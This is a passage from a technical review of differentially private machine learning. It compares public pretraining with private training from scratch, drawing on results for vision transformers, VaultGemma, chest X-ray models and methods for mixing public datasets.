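They also measured these terms while training a vision transformer, an image classifier of about 86 million parameters, on CIFAR-100. When training started from random weights, the trace rose to a high value within 5 epochs, stayed high until about epoch 40, and then fell. During fine-tuning, it dropped quickly. Public pretraining would therefore help by getting the model past the long period when noise does the most harm.

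This differs in timing from the two-phase hypothesis, under which noise does the most harm at the very start, when the trace is low. The small advantage of a less noisy first epoch fits the hypothesis better. But the models that Watson and colleagues switched from DP-SGD to SGD recovered, as one would expect if noise had only slowed them down. The formula predicts only one step ahead, so it can't rule out that some early steps have lasting effects.

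Bu and colleagues used the analysis to train a vision transformer with limited public data. They pretrained it without privacy on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, then continued training it privately on ImageNet-11k, which has 11 million images in about 11,000 classes. About 10 percent of the images were public. The model reached 41.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet-11k at $\varepsilon=8$ and 39.8 percent at $\varepsilon=2$, while the best non-private models reach about 47 percent.

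The private phase also improved the model's features for other tasks. When only a new last layer was trained, accuracy on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 10,000 species, rose from 43.5 percent after public pretraining alone to 49.1 percent after the private phase at $\varepsilon=8$. Accuracy on photographs of places rose only from 52.1 to 53.0 percent. The public and private images both came from the larger ImageNet collection, so this was an easy case for transfer. Bu and colleagues do not report a private run from scratch on ImageNet-11k, which would have shown how much the public tenth contributed.

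In the paper's theory, it is better to mix public and private gradients at every step than to use all the public data first, and the public gradients should get more weight when the privacy term is large. Steinke and coauthors trained in two stages because running both kinds of training together is cumbersome on large computer systems. If the theory is right, public-first training works well because it roughly follows the best mixture, which should shift towards private data as the curvature falls.

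### Whether noise or clipping does the damage

Bu and colleagues blame noise for the failure of private pretraining, while Watson and colleagues put more of the blame on clipping. Both groups tested noise and clipping separately. In two image and two text tasks, Bu and colleagues found that noise slowed training, while clipping alone made almost no difference to its speed. Watson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that clipping alone lowered the final accuracy considerably, while noise at the level needed for $\varepsilon=1$ left it as high as with SGD. They argue that noise pushes a model to where the loss is higher and the gradients are larger. These gradients would normally bring the model back quickly, but clipping caps them and so prevents this recovery.

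Much of the disagreement probably comes from the step size. Watson and colleagues kept it fixed, so the clipped run made smaller updates. Bu and colleagues tried four step sizes for each version, and when they trained GPT-2 on computer code from scratch, the best step size was five times as large with clipping as without. The noise-only comparison also makes noise look less harmful, because unclipped gradients are larger relative to the noise. In practice, private training uses clipping and noise together because the privacy guarantee needs both.

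Clipping shortens long gradients more than short ones, so it can change the direction of their average, which a larger step size can't correct. Watson and colleagues bound this effect with a ratio $R$, the average squared distance of the individual gradients from their mean, divided by the squared length of the mean. If clipping shortens every gradient to length $C$, their average moves at least $C(1-R/2)$ in the true direction, which guarantees progress only when $R$ is below 2. Bu and colleagues assume that the change in direction is negligible, and their experiments without noise support this. However, they name clipping as the main cause of the smaller losses in private fine-tuning.

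Pruning, which means deleting a network's smallest weights, can reduce both problems. Watson and colleagues first trained a network without privacy to see which weights stayed small. They deleted those, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained privately at $\varepsilon=1$. Accuracy rose by about 23 points when they used CIFAR-10 to choose the weights. That choice was not private, but using CIFAR-100 as public data to choose them also helped. Here the public data determined which parameters to train, not their starting values. This suggests that some of the benefit of public data comes from reducing the number of dimensions.

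### Why private fine-tuning is easier

Good pretrained features can make the number of dimensions almost irrelevant to private training. In *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study private training of the last layer alone. In their ideal case, all images of a class have identical features, and the features of different classes are as far apart as possible. They measure each image's deviation from this ideal by the largest error in any single feature. If that error is at most $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, the number of private examples needed doesn't grow with $d$.

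On CIFAR-10, the typical error was about 0.1 for a vision transformer and 0.2 for ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, and the transformer performed better. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its threshold is about 0.022, and its error is about nine times that. The theorem therefore explains why better features help, but doesn't guarantee that real networks avoid the effect of dimension. Wang and colleagues also found private fine-tuning more fragile than ordinary fine-tuning. When the features were slightly disturbed, accuracy fell as the number of features grew, although first reducing the number of dimensions restored much of the lost accuracy.

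Updating the whole network can destroy good features. In *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024) compare training only the last layer (linear probing), training all layers, and linear probing for half the epochs before training all layers for the other half. The accuracies below, in percent, are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs.

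| Noise scale | Last layer only | Last layer, then all | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

Training all the layers works best when there is little noise. With more noise, it is better to train the last layer before training all the layers, and with the most noise it is best to train only the last layer. The new last layer starts with random values, and training it first lets it adapt to the pretrained features before they change. Ke and colleagues derive the same ranking for a simplified linear network, but they only compare upper bounds on the loss, which doesn't prove the ranking. All the noisy runs fall far short of the 94.7 percent that De and colleagues reported at $\varepsilon=1$. One likely reason is the batch size of only 64, which leaves much more noise in each average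 gradient.

These results fit the decline that Watson and colleagues saw when they switched from SGD to DP-SGD. A good starting point makes the private phase easier only if private training doesn't push the model too far from it. In the proof of Theorem 2.1, the tiny private steps prevented this.

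## Large models trained with and without public pretraining

Developers of large private models usually start with a model pretrained on web data, rather than random weights, and fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD or a variant. In 2023, Ganesh and colleagues called this the default for large-scale private training. By then, researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, at $\varepsilon=1$.

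Recent guides mostly recommend the same approach. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) cover synthetic data, artificial records that imitate a private dataset and can be used in its place. For text, they conclude that privately fine-tuning a pretrained model gives the best quality, given enough private data and computing power. Tables of numbers and categories are an exception because the leading methods for them measure noisy statistics of the data and need no pretrained model.

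For images, better training techniques have not come close to replacing pretraining. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reran 11 recent techniques and found that only seven kept their full advantage on other datasets or networks. In the results they compiled, the best private accuracy on ImageNet without pretraining is 39.2 percent at $\varepsilon=8$, less than half the accuracy De and colleagues reached with pretraining at the same $\varepsilon$.

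### A language model trained privately from the start

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in 2025, is the clearest example of training without public pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it at $\varepsilon=2$ on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. They argue against using DP only in fine-tuning because a model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining, which private fine-tuning doesn't erase.

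They compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage from four options. ARC-E contains easy school science questions, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions.

| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
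| ARC-E | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as nonprivate ones from five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because VaultGemma did not consistently beat GPT-2 on the six tests with scores for both. It did better on three, two of them by less than a point, and worse on three, two of them by about 9 points or more. Private training also does not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe.

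Training worked at all because the batches were very large, with each of the 100,000 steps averaging the gradients of about 518,000 sequences. At the noise level used, the noise vector is only about 4 percent as long as the longest gradient that clipping permits. In the GPT-2 example at the start, with a batch of 1,024, it was eleven times as long. The average gradient is usually much shorter than the clipping limit, so the noise is usually more than 4 percent of the average gradient's length.

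The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. A long document fills several sequences, and the training data can include the same document up to seven times. For a detail that occurs in seven sequences, the guarantee only holds with an epsilon of 14, which would allow an outcome to become over a million times as likely. In practice, the model seems to leak much less. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model had some.

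### The price in data and computing

VaultGemma's team chose its model size and batch size using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs to predict the result of a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They assumed that the loss depends on the noise and the batch size mainly through their ratio, which let them estimate results for very large batches without running them. VaultGemma's team refined the method and predicted the model's final loss to within 1 percent.

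For a given amount of computing, the best model trained with privacy is at least ten times smaller than the best model trained without it. At $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. It must also process far more text for its size. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found the best ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 when epsilon is between 1 and 10. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, which took roughly four passes through its data.

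More computing eventually stops helping unless the dataset or epsilon also grows. With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon=1$, improvement levels off at about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient, but with a fixed dataset they also use each person's data more often, so each step needs more noise for the same epsilon.

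McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model well could take one sequence from each of a billion people, $\varepsilon\approx10$ and $10^{23}$ operations. VaultGemma's stricter epsilon was possible because its dataset contains about 13 billion sequences, each of which counts as a separate individual. Few hospitals or companies have private data on that scale. This fits the theory, in which enough private data can replace public data, but most of the tasks for which people want private training have far less data than that requires.

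VaultGemma therefore shows that private training from scratch can produce a working language model, though with serious drawbacks. It doesn't show how much public pretraining would have helped, because Sinha and colleagues don't compare it with a model of the same size that was pretrained publicly and then trained privately on the same task. Bu and colleagues have partly public ImageNet models but no private run from scratch to compare them with.

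### Learning facts under privacy

Standard test scores may understate what VaultGemma lost. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They split the output into single claims and used another language model to check each claim against the real article.

On 231 science articles, the checker accepted 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's claims, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's and 39.1 percent of GPT-2's. Wikipedia's editors created these articles after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have. On 124 articles about AI, many about products that didn't exist in 2019, the checker accepted 51.9 percent of Gemma 3's claims, 43.2 percent of VaultGemma's and 27.7 percent of GPT-2's. The exact percentages are uncertain because the checker agreed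 only moderately with human raters about which claims the source supported.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested private fine-tuning on GPT-J, a publicly pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. On the AI articles, 32.9 percent of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, compared with 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=8$. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage the model's knowledge from pretraining, but it added no facts that the test could detect, so nearly all of the facts here came from public pretraining.

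Another experiment comes closer to the 2023 comparison. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, from both pretrained and random weights. At $\varepsilon=30$, the pretrained model could learn a fact that appeared 60 times in each of 15 epochs. The randomly initialised model needed 30 appearances per epoch even at $\varepsilon=1311$, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. (The paper gives both 7 and 30 as the number the pretrained model needed at $\varepsilon=1311$.) The randomly initialised model learned nothing at strict settings, and the pretrained model also learned nothing at $\varepsilon=13$ or below.

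Pretraining couldn't have supplied these facts, because they were made up. It must have made them easier to learn, perhaps because the pretrained model had already learned English and only had to add the new associations. This would help whether or not the loss has separate basins. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

### Five starting points for chest X-rays

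Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did compare starting points on the same private task, though with much smaller models, in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They trained a network of 49.5 million parameters to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They started from random weights, from DINOv3 (a model pretrained on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images), and from weights pretrained on either labelled ImageNet photographs or MIMIC-CXR, another hospital collection of X-rays. They did the MIMIC-CXR pretraining once without DP and once with it.

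The scores below are averages over five datasets. They measure how well the network ranks patients with a condition above those without it, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Starting point | $\varepsilon\le1$ | $\varepsilon\le9$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| DINOv3 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
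| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 82.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

In the ImageNet row, pretraining adds 20.7 points over random weights without privacy but only 14.7 at $\varepsilon\le1$. This seems to contradict the observation behind the 2023 paper, but the private models that start from random weights are close to guessing, so their accuracy can hardly fall further. The randomly initialised baseline is also suspiciously weak. It scored below 53 on two of the five datasets even without privacy, so the training recipe may not have suited it.

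Without privacy, the choice of pretraining makes little difference, with ordinary X-ray pretraining beating ImageNet by about 2.5 points. At $\varepsilon\le1$, the lead grows to 15.3 points. It is 31 points on the smallest dataset, which has 12,000 training images, and between 10 and 15 points on the other four, which have at least 77,870 each. One would expect this pattern if privacy acts like a shortage of data and good pretraining leaves less to learn.

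Private pretraining can also help. Using DP during pretraining lowers performance by about 5 points at $\varepsilon\le1$, but the result still beats both kinds of pretraining on web images. This matters because MIMIC-CXR consists of hospital patients' X-rays, which arguably need protection too.

### Whether web data is public, and whether it is relevant

Tramèr and colleagues raise three objections to the usual practice. The main one is that web data may be sensitive too. People post personal details for a limited purpose, or others post them without their knowledge. GPT-2 can output the phone number of a man called Peter W., who had included it with some technical documents years earlier. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict epsilon, the model could still output his number, and the company could still call the model private. Tramèr and colleagues worry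 that such cases would damage trust in DP where it does protect everyone's data, as in a census.

They also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the value of pretraining because the "private" data closely resemble the public data. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet. CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million web images with captions, classifies 96.2 percent of CIFAR-10 correctly without any training on it, which amounts to $\varepsilon=0$. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence about private learning. Sensitive data may be rare on the web, and a similar model did only slightly better than guessing at finding tumours in microscope images.

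Their remaining objection is that the pretrained models that do best are often too large for a phone or laptop, so users have to send their data to an outside server. DP limits what the model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't hide users' messages from whoever runs the server. A smaller model trained without DP could protect its users' privacy better while revealing more about the people in its training data.

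Ganesh and colleagues write that they "concur with all the concerns". Their theorems assume that some data are public, so how those concerns are resolved affects the practical case for public pretraining but not the theorems.

*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, by Thaker, Setlur, Wu and Smith, responds to the second and third objections. They chose three tasks on which a version of CLIP does poorly without further training. The model scored 51.2 percent at detecting tumours in lymph node images, where guessing gives 50 percent, 1.64 percent at sorting satellite images into 62 classes, and 56.3 percent on another set of aerial images with 45 classes. They then trained models privately, starting from either random weights or CLIP's weights.

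Pretraining helped on all three tasks, by as much as 67 points. Training only the last layer worked better than training the whole network, by over 50 points at every epsilon on the 45-class images. Thaker and colleagues suggest that training only the last layer also reduces the need for outside servers, because it takes much less memory and computing. But users would still need the whole network to process their images.

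The direction of the gains is more convincing than their size. The private runs from scratch used batches of only 32 images and at most 10 epochs, although private training usually needs very large batches. Pretraining also helped a great deal without privacy, raising accuracy on the 45-class images from 41.9 to 93.6 percent. On the tumour images, it added up to 4 points with privacy and about 5 without. The experiments therefore support the claim that public features can help with unfamiliar private tasks, but give weaker support to the idea that they help private training in particular.

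The reply does not address the main objection. CLIP's pretraining images in these experiments came from LAION-5B, a web collection. Tramèr and colleagues note that its makers took it down because it had unintentionally indexed child sexual abuse material.

### Choosing the public data privately

Ganesh and colleagues ended their paper by asking how best to train when the public data may be far from the private task. The choice of public data matters if enough mismatch can make pretraining harmful, as Xu and Chen's theory allows. But testing many candidates on the private data uses up the privacy budget. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) propose DP-MixMin, a method that uses less of that budget.

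They first train a small model $f_i$ on each of $k$ public datasets, which costs no privacy. They then set aside part of the private data, usually 10 to 30 percent, and use it to find the weights $w_i$ that make a blend of these models predict best:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb E\big[L\big(w_1f_1(x)+\dots+w_kf_k(x),\;y\big)\big],\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad w_1+\dots+w_k=1 .$$

Here $x$ is a private example, $y$ is its correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The problem is convex and has only $k$ unknowns, so a version of DP-SGD can solve it with little harm from noise. Finally, they pretrain the full model on public data mixed in these proportions and fine-tune it privately on the rest of the private data. Each private example is used in only one of the two private steps, so the overall epsilon is the larger of the two steps' epsilons, not their sum.

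The method assumes that the best blend of models is also the best mixture of data. This is exactly true only if each small model is as good as its data allow, so the support for using the method in practice comes from experiments. On a set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the method beat an equal mixture of the public sources by 3.7 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and 2.9 at $\varepsilon=5$, on the same 50-to-100 scale as above. At $\varepsilon=1$, its final score was within a point of its score when it chose the weights without privacy.

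Chen and colleagues also tested the method on emails from the energy company Enron, with a privacy guarantee that covers all of a person's emails together. The public data were 16 kinds of openly licensed or public-domain text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At $\varepsilon=1$, the chosen mixture reduced perplexity from 19.9 to 16.8. With an equal mixture, perplexity was still 18.2 at $\varepsilon=5$. Better public data therefore helped more than a much weaker privacy guarantee, even though the method used 30 percent of the private emails to choose the weights, leaving fewer for fine-tuning.

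These results only partly answer the 2023 question, because the public sources in the X-ray experiment were other collections of chest X-rays, which are close to the private task. The method can find the most useful of the available sources, but changing their proportions won't help much if none of them closely resembles the private data.
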